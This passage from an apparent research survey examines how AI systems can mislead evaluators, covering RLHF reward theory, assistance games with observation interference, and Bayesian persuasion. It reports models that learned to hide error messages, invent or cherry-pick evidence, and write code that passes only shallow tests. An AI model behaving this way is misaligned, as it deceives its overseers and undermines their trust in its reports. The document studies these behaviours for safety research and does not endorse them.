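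A different problem arises if the agent can change what the evaluator wants. Suppose that, at a cost of 1, the office robot could make her delighted to see the letters shredded. If its objective counted the values she ended up with, this plan would be worth 10 − 1 = 9, compared with at most 5 for finding out what she already wanted, so its learning would be riggable. Cohen's formula avoids this by using a single utility function throughout, so the robot would gain nothing by changing her values. The drawback is that the robot could not represent a change in her values even if she changed her mind for good reasons.

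The environment may also be able to rewrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau consider this case for a reward maximiser with a delusion box. In a simplified version, they argue that the agent would behave exactly like one whose only goal is to survive, since it can collect full reward as long as its program stays intact.

### Training on what looks good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* also analyses how a system behaves after standard training on feedback from a human who can't see everything. Let J be the average true value of a policy's results, and J_obs the average value the human thinks they have. With enough feedback, standard training finds the policy with the highest J_obs. The gap between the two comes from overestimation, E⁺, and underestimation, E⁻, so that on average

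J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

If the trained policy maximizes J_obs but not J, and the truly best policy maximizes J but not J_obs, then the trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger. Compared with the best policy, it makes the human overestimate its results more ("deceptive inflation" in the paper), or makes her underestimate them less while achieving less ("overjustification"), or both. This result assumes, as Cohen's construction does, that the state fully determines what the human sees.

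In the paper's two examples, a system installs software and a human reads its log. In the first, the system can hide error messages, and it learns in training to do so if the human isn't suspicious enough of a log with no errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message unless the system turns on long, detailed logging, which the human dislikes. If she is too suspicious when there is no message, the system learns to clutter the log to prove that it did the work, and if she is too trusting, it learns to skip the installation.

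The paper also tests a learner that knows exactly how a simulated human forms her beliefs. It found the best policy in three of four set-ups where standard training had failed to. In one of the three, the theory predicted that the feedback would leave her values ambiguous, and the paper attributes the success to luck. In the fourth set-up, the learner kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the system was ready to hide errors, so her feedback couldn't show how she valued the two cases separately.

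### Experiments with misled raters

The robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball is an early case of a system misleading its evaluators. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the trick worked because people saw the hand from a single viewpoint. Like the office robot, the system staged a scene, but it did so because this won approval.

Language models can learn to do something similar with arguments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters to write short programs, or to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argue for the answer. They trained one version of the question-answering model using judgements of similar arguments, and another using general preferences collected from chatbot users. They then paid people to judge the results, giving them three minutes for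 each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong results that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

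Training hardly made the models' answers and programs more correct. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tended to run but failed more thorough ones. Nobody had asked either model to mislead. A detection method that works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models.

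The evaluators had little time and the models were small, so the percentages may not hold in other settings. The experiment also used models trained to win approval, an incentive that Cohen's construction removes. It shows that this incentive has effects, but doesn't test whether an agent built like Cohen's would avoid misleading its evaluator.

Later work finds related effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with the top rating to more than 80 per cent, an increase of 48 per cent from the baseline. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the training also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a model's outputs can skew the preference data used to train it, so that training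 amplifies a behaviour that the people giving feedback don't favour for its own sake.

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) tests failure-conditional anchoring, a method for training models to disclose their failures instead of falsely claiming success or saying nothing. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the method reduced both false claims and silent failures, though it was better at eliminating silent failures. It had no detectable effect on the average rate of either in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

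## What has been proved about assistants that share the human's goals?

A model trained to win approval can gain by misleading people, because winning approval is not the same as producing good results. Theorists have also studied an assistant whose payoff is defined to be the same as the human's. This assistant can't gain at her expense, so if it still does best by hiding something from her, the reason must be something other than conflicting goals, such as what each of them knows.

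### A payoff that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the basic model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer what a person wants from watching her act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot shouldn't simply adopt the wants it infers. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without wanting any itself. They therefore give the robot one fixed goal, which is to maximise the human's payoff, and leave it to find out what her payoff depends on. The game runs like this:

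1. Chance picks a starting state and a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. Both players know the probabilities, P₀, from which chance picks them.
2. The human learns θ, but the robot doesn't.
3. At each step, both players see the state and choose an action. The state, the two actions and θ determine a payoff, which counts equally for both.

In the original paper these payoffs are "rewards", but nobody reports them. The robot learns about θ only from what the human does.

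This gives the human a reason to teach. In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each, and it does best by acting on the average of the θ values it still considers possible.

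Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same calculation, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

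Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that finding the best pair of policies is equivalent to solving a POMDP for a single imaginary coordinator, who tells the human what to do for each possible θ. The number of possible instructions grows very quickly, and with three human actions and ten values of θ, there are already 3¹⁰, or 59,049, for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human knows everything to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. The method also allows for a human who isn't perfectly rational. In the larger problems it made solvable, the human still taught, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

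These results describe the best the two can do if they agree on their policies before the human learns θ. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains why this is a strong condition. Every optimal pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone, but a game with shared payoffs can also have very bad equilibria. For instance, if the human can send signals without penalty but sends them at random, the assistant has no reason not to ignore them, and if the assistant ignores them, she has no reason to send anything else. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms with which a human and an assistant who play repeatedly can each learn a near-optimal policy without agreeing on a pair first. The human rarely changes her policy, and the assistant adapts quickly.

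### When the two see different things

In the original game, both players see the whole state, so the robot has nothing to hide. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study a version in which each player receives separate observations and neither need see the state. It differs in several ways from the construction in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*:

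| | Cohen's agent | Original assistance game | Partially observable assistance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | The same observations | The whole state | Possibly different observations |
| Starting beliefs | The agent doesn't know the evaluator's prior | Both know P₀ | Both know P₀ |
| What the human does | Reports rewards by a fixed rule | Acts in the world | Acts in the world |

The human's beliefs affect what happens because she acts on them, so the assistant has to consider what she will do next as well as what it can learn from her.

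Emmons and colleagues ask whether the assistant would ever interfere with what the human sees. An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate payoff but give her a more informative observation, in Blackwell's sense. Because the effects must be the same, the definition excludes cases where the assistant has to choose between doing a job well and showing her how it went. The definition doesn't take into account what she already knows, so hiding a fact she saw a minute ago can count as interference.

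They also define interference for policies, by comparing what the human could learn from each policy if she knew how the assistant chose its actions. Suppose the assistant knows that a door is locked. Trying the handle while she watches would show her that it is locked without changing the door, so a policy of leaving the handle alone can count as interference.

### Hiding things to pass on information

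In the simplest example, the assistant tries to install software on a remote machine, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. The machine keeps no log unless the assistant turns logging on. Without a log, running the experiment is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log shows her its failures. *When Your AIs Deceive You* found that standard training on human feedback can instead teach a system to hide its failures.

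Emmons and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. Having no private information means that the human could work out everything the assistant has seen from what she has seen herself. The proof starts with any optimal pair and replaces each interfering action with the more informative alternative. The human can then add noise to what she sees and act exactly as she did before. She knows when to add it because she can work out what the assistant has seen and therefore when it would have interfered.

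Cohen's agent has no private observations either, but the office robot still misled its evaluator about the letters. The theorem assumes that the human shares the assistant's prior and picks the actions that work best with its policy. It doesn't cover this evaluator, because she started with a different belief about the machines and reported her rewards by a fixed rule.

An assistant with private information may have to interfere. In another example, the human wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics chips. She sees a list of the versions that are available, and the assistant sees which of the ten are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from her list. She gets 1 if she picks a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

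The assistant should remove every incompatible version. The human can then pick anything left on the list and be sure of getting 1. If the assistant removed nothing, she would succeed only about 53 per cent of the time, by our calculation from the probabilities in the paper's appendix. Every optimal pair for this game includes interfering actions. Choosing from the list as usual is the best she can do, so she doesn't need to decode a secret message or even know that the list has changed.

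If the assistant can send her unlimited free messages, it no longer needs to interfere, because it can tell her everything it has seen and the earlier argument applies again. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this removes the need to interfere in practice, since messages take time to read and people may not understand them. They add that sharing all private information would probably make good policies easier to compute, because the problem would become an ordinary POMDP.

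The result for policies is more reassuring. Every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere, even without messages. The shortened CUDA list shows why the two definitions give different answers. If we consider only the action, removing versions takes information away. But if the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can work out from the shortened list which versions will work, which she couldn't do from the full list.

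The proof builds the assistant's policy one step at a time. At each step, it considers the policies that belong to an optimal pair and selects the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state on average, as measured by entropy. No policy with the same effects on the world can be more informative than the selected one. Such a policy would also belong to an optimal pair, because the human could add noise and act as before, but it would leave her less uncertain, which contradicts the selection. The proof needs entropy because there may be infinitely many policies, and without a minimum, there could always be a more informative one.

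Emmons and colleagues describe this as extending to cooperative games the result that free information never hurts a single decision maker. It still allows the assistant to replace what the human would have seen. Suppose she normally sees a random number between −20 and 0 in cold weather and between 0 and 40 in warm weather. An assistant with good evidence about the temperature could overwrite this number with its own estimate. Each overwrite destroys a real signal, but if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the estimate than she would have from the random number.

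### Changing what she sees to ask a question

Besides interfering to tell the human something, as it has so far, the assistant can interfere to find out what she wants. Suppose she must choose one of two computers in a cluster to run a job. Each computer is built around either a graphics chip (GPU) or an ordinary processor (CPU), and the CPUs are made by either AMD or Intel. Later, the assistant must choose between a GPU computer and a CPU computer for her. Getting her favourite is worth 1 now and 10 later. The assistant doesn't know her preferences.

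In this case, both computers on offer are CPU computers, one from each maker. We can work out what happens if each of her possible preferences is equally likely:

| What she sees | How she chooses | Value now | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Picks her favourite maker | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One "GPU" and one CPU computer | Picks her favourite type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The truth | Uses a code: the first means GPU, the second means CPU | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

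If the human sees the truth and picks her favourite, the assistant learns which maker she prefers but has to guess between GPU and CPU later. If the assistant makes one of the computers look like a GPU computer, it learns from her choice whether she prefers a GPU or a CPU, which is more important to know.

The code in the last row works equally well without interference, so the theorem about assistants with no private information still holds. But people are unlikely to adopt such a code without agreeing on it first. Emmons and colleagues say that a human "acts naively" if she picks the option with the greatest immediate benefit whenever her choice won't change the state. They prove that in some games, every optimal pair requires either that the assistant interfere or that the human not act naively. Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't change this, because the assistant needs information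 from her.

If the human and the assistant can exchange messages freely, she can tell it what she wants and it can tell her what it knows. There is then always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere at either level and the human can take what she sees at face value. One-way messages would leave either the CUDA problem or the cluster problem unsolved. Emmons and colleagues concede that asking would be the obvious solution if the assistant had only one decision to make, but they have in mind an assistant with so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden.

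The altered display resembles the scene that the office robot staged with the scanner, but the robot's plan depended on the evaluator believing something false. The cluster trick can work even on a human who knows about it. If real GPU computers are available half the time, a computer that appears to have a GPU may really have one, so she still has good reason to pick it if she prefers GPUs.

### Humans who make mistakes

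A person who sometimes chooses badly gives the assistant another reason to interfere. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model, Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected payoff). If β is 0, she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks the best option. Between two options whose payoffs differ by d, she picks the worse one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(βd)), so she makes more mistakes when the difference is small.

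In the paper's example, the human has to run a command with one of two flags (settings that change what the command does). The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page ("man"), which gives the right flag and its value, or a short summary ("tldr"), which gives only the right flag. The summary gives her less information, so showing it counts as interference.

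With β at 1, the full page leads her to the right flag 99.9 per cent of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73.1 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. Her average payoff is

½ × 7 × 0.9991 + ½ × 1 × 0.7311 ≈ 3.86

After reading the summary, she expects the right flag to be worth 4 and picks it 98.2 per cent of the time, for an average of

4 × 0.9820 ≈ 3.93

The assistant should therefore show her the summary. Neither has private information, but the theorem about that case assumes that the human chooses optimally.

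The summary does better in this example because she can't tell from it when the choice hardly matters, so she isn't careless in those cases. Emmons and colleagues instead say that the manual page is more complicated and easier to misread, but their calculation includes no penalty for length or complexity. The paper does not test whether real people behave this way.

The advantage also depends on β. By our calculation, the full page is better in this example when β is below about 0.77. The paper's appendix proves that extra information never hurts when β is small enough. When β is large enough, she does slightly worse with information that reveals only how much better the best option is. As β becomes large, the gap between the two pages shrinks towards zero, because a nearly perfect chooser gets close to 4 with either. But for any given β, one can build a game in which the assistant should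 interfere, because multiplying all the payoffs by a number affects her choices in the same way as multiplying β by that number.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding things has both a benefit and a drawback. There are five products, each with two qualities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a product's value is the sum of the two. The human sees the first quality of every product. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can hide any of the five. The human then chooses among the rest by Boltzmann's rule. The assistant does best to hide the products with the lowest second quality, counting any it can't see as 0.5. The simulation ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

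When the assistant saw two scores and the human chose almost at random (β = 0.01), it did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her. As she became more reliable, hiding products did more harm, because it removed options she might have known to be good. When the assistant saw no scores, each extra hidden product lowered the average payoff. The best number of products to hide rose with the number of scores it saw, up to a point.

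The paper presents the payoffs as graphs, but we can calculate them exactly for two extreme humans, one who chooses at random and one who always picks the best product by the quality she sees:

| Products hidden | Random human, assistant sees 2 scores | Reliable human, assistant sees none | Reliable human, assistant sees 2 | Reliable human, assistant sees all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
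| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

When the human is reliable, an assistant that sees two scores gains only 0.02 by hiding one product and loses 0.13 by hiding four. An assistant that overestimates how often she makes mistakes could therefore lose more by interfering than it could gain.

### Why "interference" and not "deception"

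Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game can still form calibrated beliefs. Interference leaves her less certain, but about one third of the things to which she gives a probability of one third still turn out to be true.

In the CUDA example, for instance, suppose version 5 is missing from her list. If she knows the policy, she realises that the version may be unavailable or the assistant may have removed it as incompatible. With the paper's probabilities, she should think there is a one-third chance that it is available, and over many such lists it would be available a third of the time. If she takes the list at face value, she will be sure that version 5 is unavailable and will be wrong a third of the time. Her mistake does no harm in this game, because she couldn't have used the version anyway, but it could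 matter if she later moved to a machine with different software.

Emmons and colleagues relax the demanding assumption that the human knows the assistant's exact policy. If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, she only needs to know the original policy and the rule by which it changes. If she has only a prior over possible policies, her later beliefs will be calibrated as long as that prior was calibrated.

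### When they start with different beliefs

Calibration also requires the human to have the right prior over states, P₀. If her prior is wrong, knowing the assistant's policy won't correct it. The evaluator in the office could know exactly what the robot does with each machine and still be wrong about which machine is the scanner.

Different priors can also give the assistant a reason to interfere when it has no private information and the human makes no mistakes in reasoning. In our example, the human has to decide whether to install an update. Installing it is worth +1 if it is safe and −1 if it isn't. The assistant's prior probability that the update is safe is 0.9, and the human's is 0.6. Each knows the other's prior but doesn't treat it as evidence. The assistant can let both of them see a test report that is right 75 per cent of the time.

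Without the report, she installs the update, and the assistant expects this to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the report says "unsafe", her probability that the update is safe falls to 0.33 and she won't install it. The assistant's own probability would fall only to 0.75, so it would still want her to install it. The assistant expects a payoff of 0.65 if it shows her the report, so it does better to hide it. She would prefer to see it, because by her own probabilities it raises the expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.35. If they shared either prior, the assistant would have no reason to hide the report.

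A weak form of the theorem about assistants with no private information still holds. If we score every pair of policies by the assistant's prior, at least one of the best pairs involves no interference. In that pair, the assistant shows the human the report, and she installs the update regardless of what is in it. But she wouldn't follow this policy, because it looks like a mistake to her. Free messages wouldn't help, since neither of them has seen anything that the other hasn't. This is the exception that Good noticed, in which one person decides how much another should learn.

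An assistant that doesn't know her prior may have more reason to show her the report. Suppose her prior probability that the update is safe could be either 0.6 or 0.3. If it is 0.3, she would refuse the update without the report but install it if the report said "safe", so the assistant would expect 0.65 from showing her the report and nothing from hiding it. If p is the probability that her prior is 0.6, hiding the report is worth 0.8p, while showing it is worth 0.65 under either prior. The assistant should therefore show it unless p is more than about 0.81. With other numbers, uncertainty about her prior could favour hiding the report.

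Most recent work still assumes that the human and the robot share a prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows the earlier literature in making P₀ known to both players, which lets the human work out what the robot believes at each step. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats assistance as a signalling game and assumes that both players know all its parameters. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) comes close to the question of interference, since it studies a designer who shares a person's aims and chooses which features of a case to show her. Its main model assumes that her prior matches the real probabilities, and the paper leaves differing priors as an "important natural extension".

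Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption and asks how many messages a human and an AI system need to exchange before they agree. They want their estimates of some quantity, such as the expected payoff of a task, to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. An earlier result shows that two parties with a common prior need a number of messages of order 1/(δε²), however many states the task has. Without a common prior, Nayebi's upper bound is of order

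D + 1/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible states. A task that involves just 30 independent yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, so the first term can be enormous. The bound applies even to parties with unlimited computing power, and it assumes that each knows at the start what the other is in a position to know. Nayebi's result is about reaching agreement, so it doesn't settle when an assistant would gain by hiding something. But it does suggest that the free and unlimited messages in Emmons and colleagues' theorems would be even harder to provide if the two started with different beliefs.

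*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) takes a more practical approach, with a robot that estimates where a person believes objects are. The robot compares this estimate with its own beliefs and lists the objects whose locations she seems to have wrong. A language model then picks the ones that matter for her task, and the robot tells her about them. The robot doesn't need to know her beliefs in advance, but it treats any difference between her beliefs and its own as her mistake. If the robot is wrong, it will give her false information while trying to help.

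## How does the uncertainty affect an agent with aims of its own?

An assistant that shares a human's goals hides evidence from her only when it expects her to benefit. Other agents want their evaluator to make a particular decision, whether or not it is the right one, and choose what to show her to bring that decision about. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that such an agent can often gain even when the evaluator updates by Bayes' rule without error and knows exactly what the agent is trying to do.

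### A prosecutor and a judge

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the just verdict. He gets 1 if she convicts and 0 if she acquits. She gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. They assume she does what he prefers when she is indifferent. The prosecutor and judge both start with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty.

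The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to order, and must then report the full result truthfully. The judge always acquits if he investigates nothing, and convicts 30 per cent of the time if his investigation always reveals the truth. Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Anyone it implicates is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants, though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty.

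The prosecutor can change her beliefs only in ways that keep their average equal to her prior, 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any collection of posteriors with the right average can come from some investigation. He wants her to reach 0.5, the belief at which she convicts, as often as possible, and with an average of 0.3 she can't be there more than 60 per cent of the time. He reaches that limit by leaving her at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. She is then only just persuaded when she convicts and certain of the defendant's innocence when she acquits.

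A graph gives the same answer. If we plot his payoff against the probability she assigns to guilt, the line stays at 0 until 0.5 and then jumps to 1. We then draw the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below this line. It rises straight from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, and is flat after that. Its height at the prior, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, is the most he can get. The best investigation produces the beliefs at which the sloping part touches the original line, 0 and 0.5. This method, called concavification, works for any number of states, though the graph is impossible to draw when there are many. If the payoff graph bends upwards everywhere, the persuader should reveal everything, and if it bends downwards everywhere, he should reveal nothing.

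The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She reaches the right verdict 70 per cent of the time, as often as she would by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence.

### A judge whose prior he doesn't know

This assumes that the prosecutor knows the judge's prior. In our extension of the example, her prior may be 0.3 or 0.2, while his is still 0.3. If hers is 0.2, a report from the original investigation raises her belief only to 0.37, so she acquits everybody. To convince her, he needs an investigation that implicates no more than a quarter of innocent defendants. If it implicates exactly a quarter, he expects it to implicate a defendant with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475, and the judge will convict whoever it implicates, whichever prior she has.

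| Share of innocent defendants implicated | Convictions if she starts at 0.3 | Convictions if she starts at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3/7 (about 43%) | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

If p is his probability that the judge starts at 0.3, the looser investigation is worth 0.6p to him, so he should choose the more truthful one unless p is above about 0.79. A judge who does start at 0.3 benefits if his doubt leads him to choose the more truthful investigation, because it raises her share of correct verdicts from 70 to 82.5 per cent.

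*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyses persuaders who know that the other person starts with a different prior. If the persuader has a probability for each type of person he may face, he needs no new theory, as *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) points out for unknown utility functions. He can average his payoff over the types at each belief and apply the usual method to the result. In our example, the prosecutor's average payoff rises in two steps, to p when his own belief reaches 0.5 and to 1 when it reaches 0.63, at which point the more sceptical judge's belief reaches 0.5. The highest average payoff he can achieve is the larger of 0.6p and 0.475, so no investigation does better than the better of the two in the table.

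Uncertainty doesn't always make the prosecutor more truthful, though. Suppose he had prepared for a judge he knew to be sceptical, and the court then announced that it would assign the case at random, with an 85 per cent chance of the less sceptical judge. He would switch to the looser investigation, and the share of innocent defendants he implicates would rise from 25 to 43 per cent. The effect of uncertainty on disclosure therefore depends on what he believed beforehand and how he handles the uncertainty.

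### Planning for the worst judge

Some persuaders don't assign probabilities to the types of evaluator they may face. Kosterina (2022, *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*) notes that courts often assign judges at random after the prosecutor has prepared the case. In her model, the prosecutor has only a set of priors that the judge may hold. For each possible investigation, he considers the prior in that set that would give him the worst result, and he chooses the investigation whose worst result is best.

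When the only possibilities are guilt and innocence, the prosecutor's worst case is the judge with the lowest prior probability of guilt, whichever investigation he chooses. The prosecutor in our example would therefore use the more truthful investigation, however unlikely the sceptical judge was. If he had to allow for a judge who was certain of innocence, his worst case would be 0 with every investigation.

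When there are more than two states, the worst prior depends on the investigation, and extra caution can harm innocent people. Kosterina has an example with states 0, 1 and 2, which we can treat as innocence, a minor offence and a serious offence. The judge convicts if her average estimate of the state is at least 1.6, so she would acquit a minor offender if she knew the facts. Suppose first that the prosecutor knows that her priors are ¼, ¼ and ½, and that he himself thinks innocence and a minor offence are equally likely. Then suppose her prior may be any mixture of one that rules out innocence (0, ½, ½) and one that rules out a minor offence (½, 0, ½). If he wants a single incriminating message that convinces every possible judge, Kosterina's conditions give these conviction rates:

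| | Innocent | Minor offence | Serious offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knows her prior | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| He doesn't | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1 |

When the prosecutor knows the judge's prior, he concentrates wrongful convictions on minor offenders, whose cases are easiest to pass off as serious. When he doesn't know it, he has to allow for a judge who is sure that nobody is innocent. She would be too hard to convince if he implicated every minor offender, so he spreads the wrongful convictions across minor offenders and innocent people. Fewer defendants are wrongly convicted overall, but an innocent person's risk of conviction doubles.

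Kosterina proves that this hedging is general when the set contains every prior that gives each state at least some fixed fraction of its probability under a reference prior. The best investigation always leads to conviction in states where the judge would want it. In the other states, the chance of conviction is either zero or inversely proportional to how far the state falls short of her threshold, capped at 1. The chance is more likely to be positive if the persuader thinks the state is probable, if the state is close to her threshold, and if he knows little about how probable she thinks it is. As he becomes less certain of her prior, he implicates people in more states, with a lower probability in each.

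The persuader is always worse off when he knows less about the evaluator's prior. The evaluator always prefers an ignorant persuader to one who knows her prior exactly, but making an ignorant persuader more ignorant can help or hurt her. It helps her if he already has some chance of getting the outcome he wants in every state.

A persuader may also be unsure how much evidence his audience will demand. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (Sapiro-Gheiler, 2023) considers a persuader who knows only the average threshold in a population. Suppose a prosecutor faces judges who require 50 per cent certainty on average, and the prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The paper's result implies that he should clear 40 per cent of defendants completely and spread the judge's belief about the rest evenly between 0 and 1. He then gets a conviction with probability 0.3 under any distribution of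 thresholds with that average, which is half the probability he could achieve with a judge he knew to require exactly 50 per cent. He would also get 0.3 by revealing whether each defendant is guilty, provided every judge convicts when she is certain of guilt.

### When she may learn more from someone else

The judge may also hear evidence that the prosecutor didn't plan for, such as an unexpected witness. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) studies a persuader who has a best guess about such outside information but fears the guess may be wrong. She first finds the policies that do best in the worst case, in which an adversary supplies extra information and coordinates the audience's responses against her. She then uses her best guess to choose among those policies.

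The prosecutor's original investigation leaves the judge's belief in guilt at exactly 0.5, so even slight evidence of innocence will make her acquit. An adversary could design evidence that nearly always moves her belief just below 0.5 and very occasionally makes her certain of guilt, so that her belief still averages 0.5. This would reduce the prosecutor's chance of a conviction almost to zero. If he reveals the truth, further evidence can't change her belief, and she convicts with probability 0.3. Every other investigation guarantees him less, so his best guess about the outside evidence doesn't affect his choice.

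In problems with more states, Dworczak and Pavan identify which states a cautious persuader must keep distinct. She can still blur the others, using her best guess to decide whether and how. Their conclusion is therefore narrower than a rule that cautious persuaders tell the truth.

Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, start from a persuader's choices and ask what pattern would show that she reasons in this way. Besides standard rationality conditions, they require that the persuader assume the worst when the audience is indifferent, and that her fear of leaks not depend on which options the audience has. They also note that full disclosure is best if the persuader always fears that the whole truth will come out.

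Their model, however, assumes that nothing leaks if the persuader discloses nothing. This fits some situations, where outside sources add something only when combined with what the persuader disclosed, but the assumption affects the advice. Suppose the judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.6 and would convict without any evidence. If silence prevents leaks, the prosecutor should investigate nothing, since conviction is then certain. If the judge might hear from other witnesses anyway, an adversary could reduce a silent prosecutor's chance of conviction to 0.2, while revealing everything would guarantee a chance of 0.6.

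### Keeping regret small

Planning for the worst can mean giving up a great deal to guard against an unlikely judge. A persuader might instead limit his regret, which is how much more he would have got had he known which judge he faced. In our two-judge example, he can do this with three reports: "strong", which convinces either judge, "weak", which convinces only the one who starts at 0.3, and "cleared". He gives guilty defendants a strong report 79 per cent of the time and a weak one otherwise. He gives innocent defendants a strong report 20 per cent of the time and a weak one 9 per cent of the time. His regret is then about 0.10 with either judge, and no other way of reporting would give him a lower maximum regret.

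| What guides the prosecutor | Innocent defendants implicated | Convictions if she starts at 0.3 | Convictions if she starts at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is sure she starts at 0.3 | 43% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Worst possible judge | 25% | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 29% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Worst possible outside evidence | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Babichenko and colleagues use regret to study a persuader who wants someone to accept an offer but doesn't know her utility function. If he knows nothing about it, his regret can approach 1, the maximum possible, as the number of states grows. If he knows only how she ranks the states, for example that she prefers higher quality, he can keep his regret to at most 1/e, or about 0.37, however many states there are. So if he could have succeeded 60 per cent of the time with full knowledge of her utility, knowing her ranking guarantees him at least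 23 per cent. But he can't guarantee any fixed fraction of what full knowledge would have given him. The best policy often needs infinitely many messages, because he has to randomise over how much to exaggerate.

*Persuasion without Priors* (2022) applies the same approach to unknown priors and finds the clearest exception to the idea that uncertainty promotes honesty. A persuader who is slightly uncertain about the other person's prior is more truthful than one who knows it, but as the uncertainty grows, he eventually starts to lie more.

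### Working out what judges believe

A persuader can reduce his uncertainty by looking at past decisions. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025), a new prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants and that its judges know the true rate of guilt. If earlier prosecutors were as manipulative as possible, half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted ones were guilty, so the rate of guilt is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent. If they sought as many acquittals as possible, all of the convicted defendants and half of the acquitted ones were guilty, so the rate of guilt is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 per cent.

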